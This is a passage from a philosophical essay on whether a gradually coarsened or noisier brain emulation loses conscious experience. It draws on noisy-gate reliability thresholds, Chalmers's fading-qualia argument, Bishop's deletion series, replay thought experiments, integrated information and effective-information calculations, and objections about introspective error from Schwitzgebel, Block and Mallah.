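Hajek and Weller showed in 1991 that no formula built from three-input gates can tolerate more noise than voting does, as Evans and Schulman (2003) report in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*. A formula is a circuit where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. With three-input gates, such circuits can compute reliably if each gate's error probability is below 1/6, but not if it is 1/6 or higher.

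Von Neumann's scheme for carrying out any computation, not just preserving a signal, needed gates with an error rate below 0.0073, though he did not think that figure was a fundamental limit. Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of neural network theory, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

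Later work helps explain how the brain could compute reliably despite its noise. When a synapse fails, it usually sends nothing instead of the opposite signal. This does less damage, so a synapse that fails half the time is not equivalent to a gate with ε = 0.5. The brain may also use better codes than plain repetition, since repeating an analog signal over N neurons reduces its noise only by a factor of √N. Zlokapa and colleagues combined repetition with a code based on the grid cells that track an animal's location. In their simulations, the combination tolerated more noise than real neurons have, and it also had a sharp threshold. They caution that only experiments could show whether brains compute this way.

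### Redundancy and the place of the break

The limit of 1/6 applies to three-way voting. Evans and Schulman worked out the limit for any odd number of inputs, and it rises to about 0.233 for five and 0.271 for seven. At ε = 0.2, a bundle with three-way voting loses its signal, but the same calculation for five-way voting gives a steady margin of about 0.42.

An emulation can therefore break down without any of its parts becoming noisier. If the gate error stays at 0.2 and a simplification replaces five-way votes with three-way votes, the signal disappears. Coarse-graining may have the same effect, because clusters of similar neurons are natural candidates for merging into one unit. If a cluster was there to average out noise, the single unit has to be as reliable as the whole cluster was.

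Reliability also depends on the number of lines in a bundle. In a more elaborate scheme with a gate error of 0.005, von Neumann estimated that an operation would fail about 3% of the time with bundles of 1,000 lines, but only a few times in a million with 5,000. Increasing the bundle from 14,000 lines to 17,500 made the operation 1,600 times more reliable. He also guessed that if the human nervous system worked this way and made a serious error once in 10,000 years, it would need bundles of 20,000 to 30,000 lines.

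All of this assumes that the lines err independently. Redundancy doesn't help when every copy makes the same mistake. For example, three copies of the model neuron that never fired with 8-bit voltages would all stay silent, so any vote among them would also produce no spike. Rounding at random makes the errors of different copies independent, so averaging can remove them. Two emulations with rounding errors of similar size could therefore break at very different points just because one rounds at random and the other doesn't.

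### Why the break can be steep

As ε rises, the margin falls slowly at first and then quickly. Raising ε from 0 to about 0.12 lowers the margin by 0.38. Raising it from 0.15 to 1/6, a change about a seventh as large, lowers the margin by the same amount.

Behavior can change even more abruptly, because it may depend only on which way most of the lines point. For example, a bundle of a million lines might pass through 1,000 stages, after which the emulation gives the answer that most lines indicate. At a gate error of ε = 0.165, the margin settles at about 0.12, so roughly 561,000 lines are right and 439,000 are wrong, and the emulation still gives the right answer practically every time. A tester who checked only the answers would notice nothing as ε rose from 0.01 to 0.165, although the share of wrong lines would have risen from 1% to 44%. At ε = 0.17, the signal is gone well before the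 last stage, and the answer is no better than chance.

The break also comes at different points for different tasks, because the signal fades gradually when the noise is just above the threshold. At ε = 0.18, the margin is still about 0.26 after ten stages, which is enough for a large bundle, but it is below 0.01 after a hundred. If Dave's emulation worked like this, it might still flinch at a loud noise after it could no longer follow an argument about the referee. Real brains are much more complicated than bundles of voting gates, so these numbers don't carry over to Dave, but the dependence on redundancy and task length probably does.

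In this model, the chance of a right answer varies smoothly with ε for any finite bundle and number of stages, so somewhere between 0.165 and 0.17 there is an emulation that is right three times in four. Chalmers points out that in nonlinear systems generally, a small change in one quantity can produce a large change in another, but there are still intermediate cases. A series that raises ε by 0.01 at a time could skip the intermediate emulations, so behavior would seem to change in a single step. Smaller increments would show a short stretch of emulations that answer less and less reliably.

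## Testing whether experience stays constant until behavior changes

In the voting model, the share of wrong lines can rise from 1% to 44% before anyone talking to the emulation notices a difference. On the constancy view, Dave's headache is as strong at 44% as it was at 1%, and it weakens only when his behavior changes. This view is the closest to Chalmers's own, though his argument only partly supports it.

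### What the grain clause allows

Chalmers requires isomorphs to match only at a grain fine enough to fix behavioral dispositions, so an emulation that replaces each cluster of neurons with a single unit can still be Dave's isomorph. It judges, as Dave does, that its head is throbbing, and by Chalmers's principle the headache should be unchanged. The same reasoning applies at each later step until the dispositions change.

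Someone who doubts Chalmers's principle could argue more directly that experience stays constant until behavior changes. If the headache had dulled to a twinge before the behavioral break, the emulation would be like Joe, reasoning perfectly well but confidently wrong about its own pain. It also could not secretly know better, as Searle's patient does. Chalmers finds no room in the system for the patient's hidden beliefs, and a coarser emulation has even less because it has fewer states. Noise adds activity, but random activity is unlikely to amount to a hidden belief or a wish to scream.

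Read literally, though, the grain clause allows too much. The small system with two switches, x and y, has four joint states, and a single dial with four positions could move through the same states by the same rules. Described as one part with four states, the two systems are identical, and that description fixes everything each would do. We could also describe Dave's whole brain as one part with an astronomical number of states, and a machine that looked up each next state in an enormous table would match it. Chalmers probably doesn't intend this, since he defines organization as interaction between components and works mostly at the level of neurons. But dispositions alone don't settle how much merging his principle permits, so a defender of constancy needs a further reason to stop at clusters rather than at brain regions or the whole brain.

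The switch from the dancing-qualia argument offers a test that doesn't depend on the clause. Dave's emulation has his original visual region and its coarsened version side by side, with a switch between them. If both send the same signals to the rest of the emulation, Dave notices nothing when someone flips the switch, even while he stares at the uniforms. If the two regions produced very different color experiences, his experience would change greatly with each flip without his noticing. Chalmers finds this harder to believe than anything about Joe.

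The test could miss small differences in experience. Chalmers grants that there may be nine shades between a dark red and a slightly darker one, with no two neighbors distinguishable. The test also requires the emulation's internal processing, not just its behavior, to stay the same. A coarse visual region could send slightly wrong signals that redundancy elsewhere corrects before they affect what Dave says. Flipping the switch would then change what happens inside the emulation, so the argument that there is no room for a difference would no longer be conclusive.

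### After the behavioral break

Once Dave's behavior starts to change, constancy no longer requires his experience to stay the same, and a decline is easy to accept. Besides falling asleep, Chalmers's examples include the chain of ancestors from people back to trilobites, and the color vision of dogs. A dog's experience of color is presumably less rich than a person's, but a dog is also worse at telling colors apart. If a late emulation of Dave can no longer distinguish scarlet from crimson and no longer claims to, it could have lost some of its experiences of red without anyone being badly mistaken.

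The decline may be fast. In the voting model, a long computation works at a gate error of 0.165 and fails at 0.17, so a headache that lasted exactly as long as the behavior would disappear within that narrow range. This differs from the sudden disappearance Chalmers objects to, in which experience vanishes at an arbitrary point where nothing else important happens. Here the emulation's ability to think collapses over the same range, and some intermediate emulations work some of the time.

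Because different abilities break at different points, "until behavior changes" has to apply part by part. Suppose coarse-graining deletes the synapses that store a childhood phone number, and nothing at the game reminds Dave of it. One of his dispositions has changed, but it is hard to believe his headache has. In a more plausible version of constancy, the headache stays the same until the dispositions connected with it change.

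### Where the argument stops carrying over

Chalmers could drop the assumption that Robot lacks experience once he found its consequences incredible. In a degradation series, we can't drop the corresponding assumption that the final emulation lacks Dave's headache, because no amount of puzzlement about the middle of the series would persuade anyone otherwise. The argument can therefore only constrain how experience is lost.

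Chalmers denies that his fading-qualia argument is a slippery-slope argument. A slippery-slope argument about heaps of sand ignores the borderline cases between a heap and a single grain. Chalmers says he allows for intermediate cases but finds them implausible on independent grounds, because they would contain subjects like Joe. When an emulation is degraded step by step, some intermediate cases must exist unless experience vanishes at a single step. Chalmers's grounds for doubting them apply only while the emulation still functions well enough to be like Joe.

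Chalmers claims only that a rational subject whose cognitive mechanisms are unimpaired can't be badly wrong about their experience. Some patients with blindness denial insist that they can see when they probably have no visual experience at all. Chalmers accepts that these patients are badly wrong, but replies that their belief-forming mechanisms are damaged and that in such systems "anything goes".

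Suppose an emulation in the middle of the break answers correctly three times in four, but on one run happens to get every question right, including the ones about its head. It is not Dave's isomorph, because it would often have answered differently, and it is not an unimpaired subject either. We therefore can't infer anything from Chalmers's premise about whether it has a throbbing headache, a twinge or no pain on that run. Bostrom's case for fractional experience starts from runs of this kind.

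It is less clear whether the premise covers an emulation just before the break, when 44% of the lines are wrong but the answers are still right. Dave's own synapses fail about half the time, and nobody calls him impaired for that reason, so a high error rate alone may not make the emulation impaired. Whether a person's judgments are trustworthy seems to depend on how reliably the whole brain produces them, and redundancy preserves that reliability until the break. If this is right, the premise does apply just before the break, and it remains the main support for the claim that experience stays constant until behavior changes.

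### Deleting what never runs

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, used Chalmers's method to argue against him, with a series of changes that alter what the system would have done with other inputs but not its actual activity.

A small machine that Bishop takes from Alan Turing illustrates the idea. Its wheel moves through three positions, one per second, unless someone applies a brake, and a lamp lights at one of the positions. The machine's rule table has six entries, one for each position with the brake on and one for each with it off. If the brake stays off for a minute, the machine uses only three of them. Deleting the other three beforehand would not change what the wheel and lamp do during that minute.

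Bishop then imagines a robot whose program reproduces the fine-grained organization of a conscious system. The robot looks at a motionless red square and keeps reporting its color. He deletes, one at a time, the branches of the program that this run doesn't take, until only a fixed sequence of states remains, in effect a recording of the run. If the first robot sees bright red and the last sees nothing, the red must start to fade at some deletion. But each deletion removes only steps that the computer was never going to carry out. Bishop finds it implausible that removing them could affect the experience, and concludes that if the first robot has it, the last one does too.

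He regards this as a disaster for functional accounts of experience, because fixed sequences are everywhere, and Hilary Putnam had shown how to find them. A counter that runs from 1 to 6 goes through the sequence q1, q2, q3, q1, q2, q3 if we label counts 1 and 4 as q1, 2 and 5 as q2, and 3 and 6 as q3. With enough labels, a car's odometer could go through the robot's sequence, and it would then have to experience red.

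In Bishop's series, it matters whether experience is supposed to stay constant as long as the robot's outputs do or as long as its dispositions do. The outputs stay the same to the end, so if experience depends on them, the recording experiences red. The dispositions begin to disappear with the first deletion, so if experience depends on dispositions, deleting a rule that never operates can change it.

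Chalmers accepts the dispositional version. In *The partial brain thought experiment*, Mallah quotes his reply that the deletions turn the robot into a "wind-up" system and plausibly destroy its beliefs along the way. A robot with no beliefs about its experience can't be wrong about it, so the fading-qualia argument doesn't apply, and experience can fade. Chalmers concedes that it may be hard to see how unused possibilities could affect experience, but adds that the same is true of any physical property.

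Bishop had tried to block this kind of reply. He supposes that damage cuts the robot's camera off from the memory that holds its current image, which then always contains a red square. The robot will now report red whatever is in front of it. But its program runs as before on the same data, so Bishop sees no reason for its experience to change, and infers that sensitivity to input can't be essential to experience. The example doesn't establish this, because the robot has lost only its sensitivity to the outside world. If someone wrote a blue square into the memory by hand, the program would respond to it. Chalmers likewise distinguishes a blind person, whose thoughts could still have gone differently, from a humanoid preprogrammed to go through one series of brain states.

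Mallah also thinks that a system performs a real computation only if it would respond correctly to inputs it never receives, but finds Chalmers's reply inadequate for some of the intermediate robots. Suppose the deletions turn only the visual regions into a recording and spare the regions that form beliefs about experience, so the robot still believes that it sees red. If its visual experience has gone, the robot is wrong in the way that Chalmers found implausible. If the experience remains, a recording is enough to supply part of the robot's experience. Mallah accepts that the robot is wrong, and compares the series to one in which less and less of a brain remains.

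This objection also applies to ordinary degradation series that proceed region by region. Chalmers could answer that a belief about seeing red isn't fully intact if the visual regions behind it can't respond to anything, because the belief then lacks its usual causes. That would make beliefs depend on nearly the whole brain, which is possible, but his premise would then apply to fewer damaged systems.

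Mallah's other objection is that a dualist could adapt Chalmers's reply and say that replacing neurons with silicon also destroys beliefs gradually without changing behavior, so Joe isn't mistaken either. This objection seems weaker, because Bishop's deletions change how the system would respond, while a good silicon chip does not. A dualist who says that the chip destroys beliefs has to separate belief from functioning altogether, which Chalmers had already listed among the drawbacks of resisting his argument.

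Restricting constancy to the relevant dispositions doesn't avoid Bishop's problem. He could delete the transitions connected with Dave's headache last, and each deletion would still remove something that never runs. Anyone who ties experience to dispositions has to accept that unused possibilities matter to experience. The alternative is to accept that recordings have experiences, which looks worse because other objects so easily count as recordings under Putnam's labels.

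### Playing a brain back

Even in Bishop's pruned program, each state still brings about the next. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, remove that as well. In their thought experiment, a participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while a device records every electrical spike of every neuron in her brain. The experimenters then change her brain in stages:

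1. They force every neuron to repeat its recorded spikes and override all other influences on it. Her motor neurons fire as before, so she presses the button.
2. They block all the synapses. No spike changes, because the synapses had already stopped influencing when neurons fire.
3. They cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive, and replay the recording in both pieces. Further cuts would eventually leave single neurons scattered about, each firing at the right moments.

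Gidon and colleagues ask at which stage various theories imply that she stops experiencing green. Integrated information theory (IIT), which measures consciousness by the cause-and-effect relations within a system, implies that she stops at the first stage. Theories that identify experience with the brain's electromagnetic field imply that it can continue until the surgery alters the field. The researchers find nothing that clearly prevents even a scattered brain from being conscious in several other theories, including those based on the firing of particular neurons, on feedback between brain areas, and on the broadcasting of information across the brain. Supporters of these theories could add a requirement that neurons actually influence one another, but Gidon and colleagues ask what would justify it besides the wish to avoid concluding that scattered brains are conscious.

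The participant loses her dispositions at the first stage, because from then on she would press the button even if the light were red. If she still experiences green, experience can outlast the dispositions that normally go with it, and Dave's experience needn't decline at the same rate as his behavior once his behavior changes. If she no longer experiences green, identical spikes can accompany different experiences.

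Gidon and colleagues point out that replaying the activity of a heart's cells would still pump blood, and they ask why a brain should differ. The comparison shows that replay can preserve what an organ produces, but it doesn't show that experience is such a product. Someone who thinks experience depends on organization will say that replay removes that organization.

A limited version of the question might be testable. Electrodes in the visual cortex already give some blind people visual experiences. If experience requires neurons to affect one another, an implant that controlled too large an area could reduce what the patient sees, even though it imposed better patterns of activity. Unlike the fully replayed participant, this patient would still control her own speech, so her report would be some evidence of what she sees.

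### Different theories, different grains

Chalmers chooses his grain by looking at behavior, but in some theories of consciousness the right grain depends on the system's internal causes. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) considers every possible size of unit, from brain regions through neurons down to atoms and below. In this theory, the right grain is the one at which the system's integrated information is greatest. Integrated information is roughly the causal power the system has as a whole beyond that of its separate parts. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) predicts that the units at this grain will typically be large, each made of many smaller units.

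Noise can affect which grain scores highest on IIT's measure. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) analyzes two units that each compute an unreliable version of the logical operation AND. Under the latest version of the measure, whether the pair scores higher as one large unit or as two small ones depends on how unreliable they are. Adding noise to Dave's emulation step by step could therefore change the grain that matters for experience without changing his behavior. However, IIT concerns physical causes, so it would have to be applied to the chips that run Dave's program, and their parts needn't correspond to his simulated neurons.

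Moyal, Fekete and Edelman (2019), in *Dynamical Emergence Theory (DET)*, object to the search for a single best grain. They match the contents of experience to coarse states of a system's overall activity, and hold that descriptions at several levels can be valid at once. On their theory, ordinary digital computers have no experience, because only convention links a computer's voltages to the symbols they stand for. If they are right, Dave's emulation has no experience to lose unless it runs on unusual hardware. For a system that can have experience, the theory fits the end of a noise series well, because the amount of experience is zero, its lower limit, when any sequence of states is possible and the activity no longer distinguishes one condition from another.

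### A measure that can rise as detail disappears

An internal measure of this kind doesn't always fall when an emulation gets coarser. Effective information, for example, measures how much information a system's present state provides about its next state when an experimenter sets the system to each possible state equally often, and it can rise at a coarser grain. It doesn't measure experience, but IIT researchers have adapted its method of comparing a system at finer and coarser grains.

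*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives the formula and a family of examples. The four-state version is easy to work out. A system in state 1, 2 or 3 goes next to state 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each, and a system in state 4 always stays there.

Let p(j|i) be the probability that state i leads to state j, and let p(j) be the average of that probability over all n starting states. Effective information is then

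EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂[p(j|i)/p(j)]

Here p(j) is 1/4 for every state. Each of the first three states contributes log₂[(1/3)/(1/4)] = log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits, because being in one of them rules out only state 4 as the next state. State 4 contributes log₂[1/(1/4)] = 2 bits, because it determines the next state completely. The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 ≈ 0.81 bits.

States 1, 2 and 3 can be merged into a single state A without losing any distinction that affects what happens next. A always leads to A, and state 4 always leads to state 4. Each of the two states has an average probability of 1/2, so each contributes log₂[1/(1/2)] = 1 bit, and the effective information, their average, rises to 1 bit.

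Merging state 1 with state 2 and state 3 with state 4 instead does great damage. Each merged state then leads to itself with probability 2/3 and to the other with probability 1/3.

| Grouping | Effective information |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 all separate | 0.81 bits |
| 1, 2 and 3 merged; 4 separate | 1 bit |
| 1 and 2 merged; 3 and 4 merged | 0.08 bits |

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* describes the same contrast in a network of four on-off units, where one way of combining the units raises effective information from 1.15 to 1.55 bits and another lowers it to 0.18. So we learn little from the number of parts a designer merges unless we also know which ones. Grouping can also raise effective information in a system without noise. Hoel describes six perfectly reliable AND gates that go from 2.43 to 3 bits under the right grouping, because many of their detailed states lead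 to the same next state.

These calculations regroup the states of one system, whereas a degradation series replaces one system with another. Suppose a designer builds the machine that has only the states A and 4. If we score each machine at its finest grain, the replacement raises the score from 0.81 to 1. If we score each at its best grain, as IIT does with its own measure, both score 1. A theory that scores systems at their best grain could therefore be consistent with experience staying constant over many steps of coarse-graining, even if behavior plays no part in the theory.

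The effect of noise on effective information depends on the grain at which it is measured. A single line that copies one bit with error probability ε has an effective information of 0.92 bits when ε is 0.01, but only 0.35 when ε is 0.165. The majority in a million-line voting bundle is still preserved through a long computation at 0.165, so a measure that tracks only the majority stays close to 1 bit there and drops to almost nothing by 0.17. Experience would therefore decline from the first step if it followed the individual lines, but stay the same until the majority is lost if it followed the bundles.

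The figure for the bundle assumes that the bundle starts in one of its two settled conditions, with a clear majority for yes or for no. But Hoel's formula gives every possible state equal weight, and a million lines set at random almost always split nearly evenly, which practically never happens in a working bundle. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges that others have criticized the equal weighting. The basic finding doesn't depend on this formula, since *Consilience in Causation* found that coarser descriptions can score higher on more than a dozen measures of causation. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), some later versions of the theory also require the coarse states to predict the fine ones to a set accuracy. State A might fail this requirement because it leaves three equally likely possibilities.

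In his newer theory, Hoel also drops the idea of a single best grain and calculates what each grain adds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four-state system scores 0.41 at its finest grain and 1 after the good merger, so the coarser grains add 0.59. The machine built with only two states scores 1 at its finest grain, so coarser grains add nothing. Both reach the same maximum, but only the four-state system has causal structure at more than one grain. If experience depended on how causal structure is spread across grains, it could change at the first merger, long before Dave said anything different.

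## Testing whether experience dulls or shrinks without being noticed

If Dave's experience can change at an early merger, the emulation will go on describing the basketball game as if nothing had changed. Whether its experience dulls, or shrinks as sight and then hearing drop out, the emulation will be wrong about that experience and have no way to find out. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational subject could be so wrong about its own experience. Several philosophers disagree, and their reasons apply better to some degraded emulations than to others.

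### Paler or smaller

Paler colors may not be a sign of fading experience. Besides Joe's tepid pink, Chalmers mentions the faintest of reds and a scene darkened almost to black. But Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, doubts that seeing pink is a lesser experience than seeing red, since it seems to be just an experience of a different color. Someone looking at a pale pink wall is as fully conscious as someone looking at a red one, and seeing black is still a visual experience. So an emulation's colors could get paler at every step without its experience coming any closer to disappearing. Block (2023), in *The Border between Seeing and Thinking*, also questions whether damage to the mechanisms of consciousness would wash out colors. Both let the example stand, since Chalmers only needs Joe to be badly wrong in some way.

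If experience keeps shrinking, eventually none is left. It can shrink in very small steps, one patch of the visual field at a time, so no single step has to wipe out all of sight. Searle imagined this in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where a patient knows that he is going blind but can't say so.

Chalmers, who rules out such hidden knowledge, grants that replacing neurons with chips might just conceivably change an experience from red to blue. But he argues that going from enjoying the game to silent horror is a much bigger change. If it happened without any change in organization, he says, thoughts would depend arbitrarily on matter, because the same organization would produce delight when made of neurons and despair when made of silicon.

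This reply depends on the organization staying the same, so it can fail in a degradation series. Suppose a designer coarsens the visual model until its output is useless, then retunes the speech regions so that the emulation still gives Dave's usual answers. The regions in between now receive signals that the same regions in Dave's brain never would. The emulation could come to believe that it has gone blind, like Searle's patient, while the retuned speech regions keep it from saying so. This is another reason not to retune. Without retuning, such a belief would normally show up in what the emulation says.

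### Brains with parts missing

In Mallah's version, the patient doesn't know about the shrinking. He imagines removing parts of a brain and supplying, at each cut, the signals that the missing part would have sent. The rest then works exactly as it would have in the whole brain. Mallah thinks it is impossible for experience to stay unchanged as the remaining part gets smaller, and implausible for it to vanish all at once, so he concludes that it must gradually diminish.

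In his example, a person adds 23 and 45 mentally and thinks that they make 68 and that there was no need to carry. Removing the parts of the brain that handle the last digits leaves a brain that thinks "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_" and still thinks there was no need to carry. It knows nothing of 3 plus 5, but it believes it has added two-digit numbers because every signal it receives is one that a complete addition would have produced.

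The same could happen on a larger scale. A partial brain that loses its visual system but keeps its belief-forming regions will still believe that it sees, like the robot whose visual regions became a recording. Mallah concludes that no single inner viewer surveys all of a person's experience and would notice a gap. How wrong the brain becomes depends on which regions are removed first. If the belief-forming regions go first, the brain may still see for a while, but it has no beliefs about seeing that could be false.

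The imposed signals must match what the missing part would have sent. If the sum were 27 plus 45, the missing part would have sent a carry, and without it the rest would get 6 as the tens digit instead of 7. Random signals would almost never be right. Even if the missing part sends only 100 yes-or-no signals, a random set matches them about once in 10^30 tries. A device could work out the right signals, but then it would be doing the missing part's job, and Chalmers could treat it as a replacement that leaves experience unchanged. The brain is really partial only if the right signals come from luck or a recording, and a recording fails as soon as someone sets a different sum.

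Chalmers can therefore deny that a partial brain is an unimpaired subject. But the example still shows how a subject could miss a loss even if the part that makes the judgment works perfectly, as the part that adds the tens does.

### Denying blindness and paralysis

Some real patients make errors about as large as Joe's. In Anton syndrome, blind patients deny that they are blind, and Mogensen thinks Chalmers has to explain why Joe's unnoticed blindness would be harder to accept. Chalmers again answers that such patients have damaged belief-forming mechanisms, whereas Joe reasons well and doesn't confabulate.

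Block thinks that people who reason well could still misjudge their own experience, because judging an experience depends on a link separate from the mechanisms for reasoning, evaluating and deciding, and that link could fail on its own. His main example is patients who deny that one side of their body is paralyzed. When a doctor asks them to raise the paralyzed arm, they say that they are moving it, though they can see that it is still. Block cites research suggesting that they are probably not hallucinating the movement, so they may experience a motionless arm while claiming that it moves.

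The evidence is weaker than Block needs. He concedes that in the videos he has seen, nobody asks the patients whether they experience moving the arm, so they may be wrong about the arm but not about their experience. Unlike Joe's error, theirs also causes other problems, because they try to walk and fall over. The patients make it more credible that judgment can fail to match experience in a damaged brain, but not that this can happen when everything else works.

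### Whose reports to trust

Schwitzgebel considers the people Chalmers wants to persuade. They suspect that Robot experiences nothing, even though it talks of vivid colors, so they already distrust what it says. The argument requires them to trust the same words from systems partway along the series, and Schwitzgebel sees no reason why they should. They could extend their trust in Dave forward along the series, or their distrust of Robot backward, and the setup gives them no basis for deciding which to do or how far to go. In an earlier post with the same title (2022), he writes that small steps don't help: "Gradualness is no assurance against error."

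Insisting that introspection is never wrong doesn't help either, because the doubters would then say that Robot only produces sentences that sound like introspection, and they could say the same of Joe.

Schwitzgebel also explains why Joe would make mistakes. He imagines a deliberately simplified introspection module that sends queries to other brain regions and judges from their replies what the person is experiencing. Surgeons replace the region responsible for thirst with chips. The chips are designed to send the module the same signal the neurons would have sent, so the module concludes that the thirst is as vivid as ever, whether or not any thirst remains. In the 2024 post, Schwitzgebel compares this to looking at a red tree through a device that turns its light green. It should be no surprise that even a viewer with excellent eyesight will call the tree green.

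Block objects that Chalmers can call Joe free of malfunction only by ignoring experience. People who see pink normally judge that they see pink. Joe sees pink but judges that he sees bright red, which looks like a failure of introspection. Joe does function normally in the sense that his parts affect one another as Dave's do. But Block argues that insisting on this sense assumes that experience depends only on such effects, which is what Chalmers set out to show.

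Block also isn't persuaded by how reliable introspection is in familiar cases. If he texts himself that he has run out of milk, the message is good evidence that he used to have some. But it would be misleading if the world had come into existence a moment ago with the message already in it. Such a world is absurd judged by familiar cases, but that doesn't make it impossible.

These objections weaken the argument. Every human whose introspection we have relied on had both living neurons and a normal organization, so we can't tell from those cases which of the two keeps introspection accurate. But Chalmers can reply that the molecular details of a brain change constantly, and that there is no selection pressure to keep them steady as long as the brain functions. If experience could vary with details that don't affect function, our own might be shifting all the time without our noticing. Block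 could answer that the biology that matters stays fairly constant, but he admits that his account of what matters is vague.

Both critics are more open to machine experience than their objections may suggest. Schwitzgebel accepts a conclusion similar to Chalmers's, but for a different reason. He argues that the universe probably contains many intelligent species, and that humans would have to be very lucky to be among the few made of the right material for experience. Mogensen finds Block's objection understandable but thinks that something bizarre is going on in Joe, and wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

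### Experience without access

Theories of vision disagree about whether people can report everything they experience. Philosophers call a mental state accessible if it is available for reasoning, planning and report. On the global workspace theory, as Block describes it in *Theories of Consciousness*, experience consists in broadcasting information from perceptual systems to all the mechanisms that use it, so experience is always accessible. Victor Lamme's theory instead ties visual experience to feedback among visual areas at the back of the brain, and this activity may never reach the systems that produce reports. Mogensen points out that if Lamme is right, introspection could fail to match experience even in a healthy brain.

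Infants may have experiences that their thinking can't access. Block argues that between 6 and 11 months they tell colors apart almost as well as adults do, but without special training they don't use color in reasoning, as they do an object's location and kind. He concludes that they experience colors to which their thinking has no access. A critic could reply that their color vision isn't conscious yet. It is hard to see what experiment would settle this, since researchers learn about experience mainly through reports. *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (Block, 2008) starts from the problem of separating experience from access to it.

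The infants would have experience that they can't report, whereas Joe reports experience that he doesn't have. If experience and report can separate at all, Joe's condition becomes easier to believe, but it doesn't follow that people can sincerely report experience they lack.

### Reports from a degraded emulation

Schwitzgebel's argument is somewhat weaker for emulations. It relies on a fluent Robot at the end of the series whose reports a doubter must already reject, but a degradation series ends with an emulation that says nothing coherent. The emulations before the behavioral break all talk like Dave, so anyone who grants that the first one has experience has no obvious place to begin distrusting them. A series with retuning is an exception because it could end in a fluent program that keeps hardly any of Dave's organization. Anyone who doubts that program has the same reason to doubt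 its near neighbors.

Emulations help the critics in another way. Coarsening and noise change the emulation's organization, which Chalmers himself thinks matters, so there is more reason to expect some loss of experience. Whether the emulation would notice the loss depends on which parts the designer degrades.

### Coarsening the visual model

When an emulation is coarse only in its visual model, some kinds of loss must show in its behavior. If Dave can tell apart 200 shades of red, the visual model must be able to send at least 200 different signals about a patch of cloth. A model that can send only 128 would send the same signal for some pair of shades, and the emulation would fail to tell them apart. Joe finds many shades alike but still sorts them all correctly. A visual model that has stopped distinguishing the shades can't produce that condition.

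Other details could disappear without any loss of experience. Black and white stripes look uniformly gray if more than 50 pairs fit into one degree of the visual field. Red and green lights that alternate more than ten times a second can look steadily yellow. Block reviews evidence that the early visual system registers such stripes and flicker anyway. In an experiment by Haynes and Rees, scans of the first visual area of the cortex predicted the orientation of stripes that people couldn't consciously see, while scans of two later areas did not. Block infers that differences confined to the earliest stages don't affect experience. If so, a designer could delete the emulation's response to invisible stripes without removing anything Dave experienced.

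The hard cases are changes to how the visual model computes its signals. For example, a designer might replace a feedback loop between visual areas with a one-way calculation that gives the same result. Lamme's theory holds that the feedback is essential to Dave's visual experience, so the experience may be gone. Global workspace theory implies that his experience is unchanged, because the same information reaches the rest of the emulation.

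For anyone who takes Lamme's theory seriously, an unnoticed loss of experience is more believable here than in Chalmers's case. The emulation has lost something that a scientific theory ties to experience, and Schwitzgebel's module explains why it wouldn't know. Chalmers could reply that the two versions are still isomorphs at a coarser grain, but whether that reply works depends on how much merging his principle allows.

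### Coarsening the self-monitoring parts

If we coarsen only the regions that form judgments about experience and leave the visual model alone, a large unnoticed loss of experience is less believable than in Chalmers's case, because it is hard to see what would cause it. If visual experience depends on the visual regions, Dave's is intact and he just has cruder opinions about it.

Schwitzgebel also considers the possibility that a person experiences whatever their introspection module represents. Coarsening the module could then remove some experience, and Dave might lack the concepts or memory to notice, much as people can miss a slight change in a shade of maroon after a blink. But the experience couldn't be much poorer than the judgments, since the judgments would determine what the experience is like. If the coarse module no longer distinguishes two shades of maroon, Dave will also stop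 claiming that they look different.

Coarse monitoring can, however, hide later losses. In an extreme case, the monitoring regions always return "vivid". The designer could then ruin the visual model, and the emulation would still claim to see clearly, though it could no longer follow the game. That would resemble blindness denial, which Chalmers's premise allows.

### Adding noise everywhere

Noise throughout the emulation affects both the visual model and the monitoring regions. In the voting model, 44% of the lines in a bundle can be wrong while the majority stays right. If the monitoring regions receive only the majority, they get the same signal as before and could miss a loss. But they might receive more than the majority. Two lines picked at random disagree about 2% of the time when 1% of lines are wrong, and 49% when 44% are wrong. A region that compared a few lines would therefore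 detect the noise long before the majority became wrong.

Brains may do something similar, if Pouget's team is right that variation in neurons' responses helps the brain estimate how uncertain it should be. A noisier Dave would then become less sure of what he sees, and might say so.

So before behavior breaks down, an unnoticed loss of experience seems less believable here than in Chalmers's case, because something in the noisy emulation's processing might alert it, whereas nothing in Joe's could alert him. We also have less reason to expect a loss, since Dave's experience was vivid even though his own synapses failed about half the time. And if a little extra noise could dull experience unnoticed, ordinary fluctuations in the brain's noise might be dulling ours without our noticing.

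Near the break, the monitoring regions start to fail along with everything else, and the emulation could easily be wrong about its headache. But its reports also change. It may call the headache terrible when someone asks, then deny having one when they ask again.

Noise also complicates the test in which someone switches between two versions of Dave's visual region. Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, points out that if the brain is random, a circuit and its exact duplicate may drift into different states. Alternating between them could produce a pattern that neither would produce alone. Suppose each region's signal for the brightness of a uniform randomly moves up or down by 0.1 units at each time step. After 100 steps, the two signals typically differ by about 1.4 units, so switching causes a jump about 14 times as large as either region makes in one step. Dave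 might notice the jump even if both regions gave him equally vivid experience. A fair test would also switch between two copies of the same noisy region. If he notices those switches just as often, then his noticing a switch between the two versions is no evidence that one gives him a duller experience.

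## Testing whether the amount of experience falls while its character stays the same

Dave's emulation could lose experience without being wrong about it, as long as what remained stayed the same in character. Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that the amount of an experience can fall, perhaps to a fraction of one stream, without its character or extent changing. He bases this on cases of copied brains and unreliable computers, so it should fit a noisy emulation better than it fits Joe.

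### Copied brains

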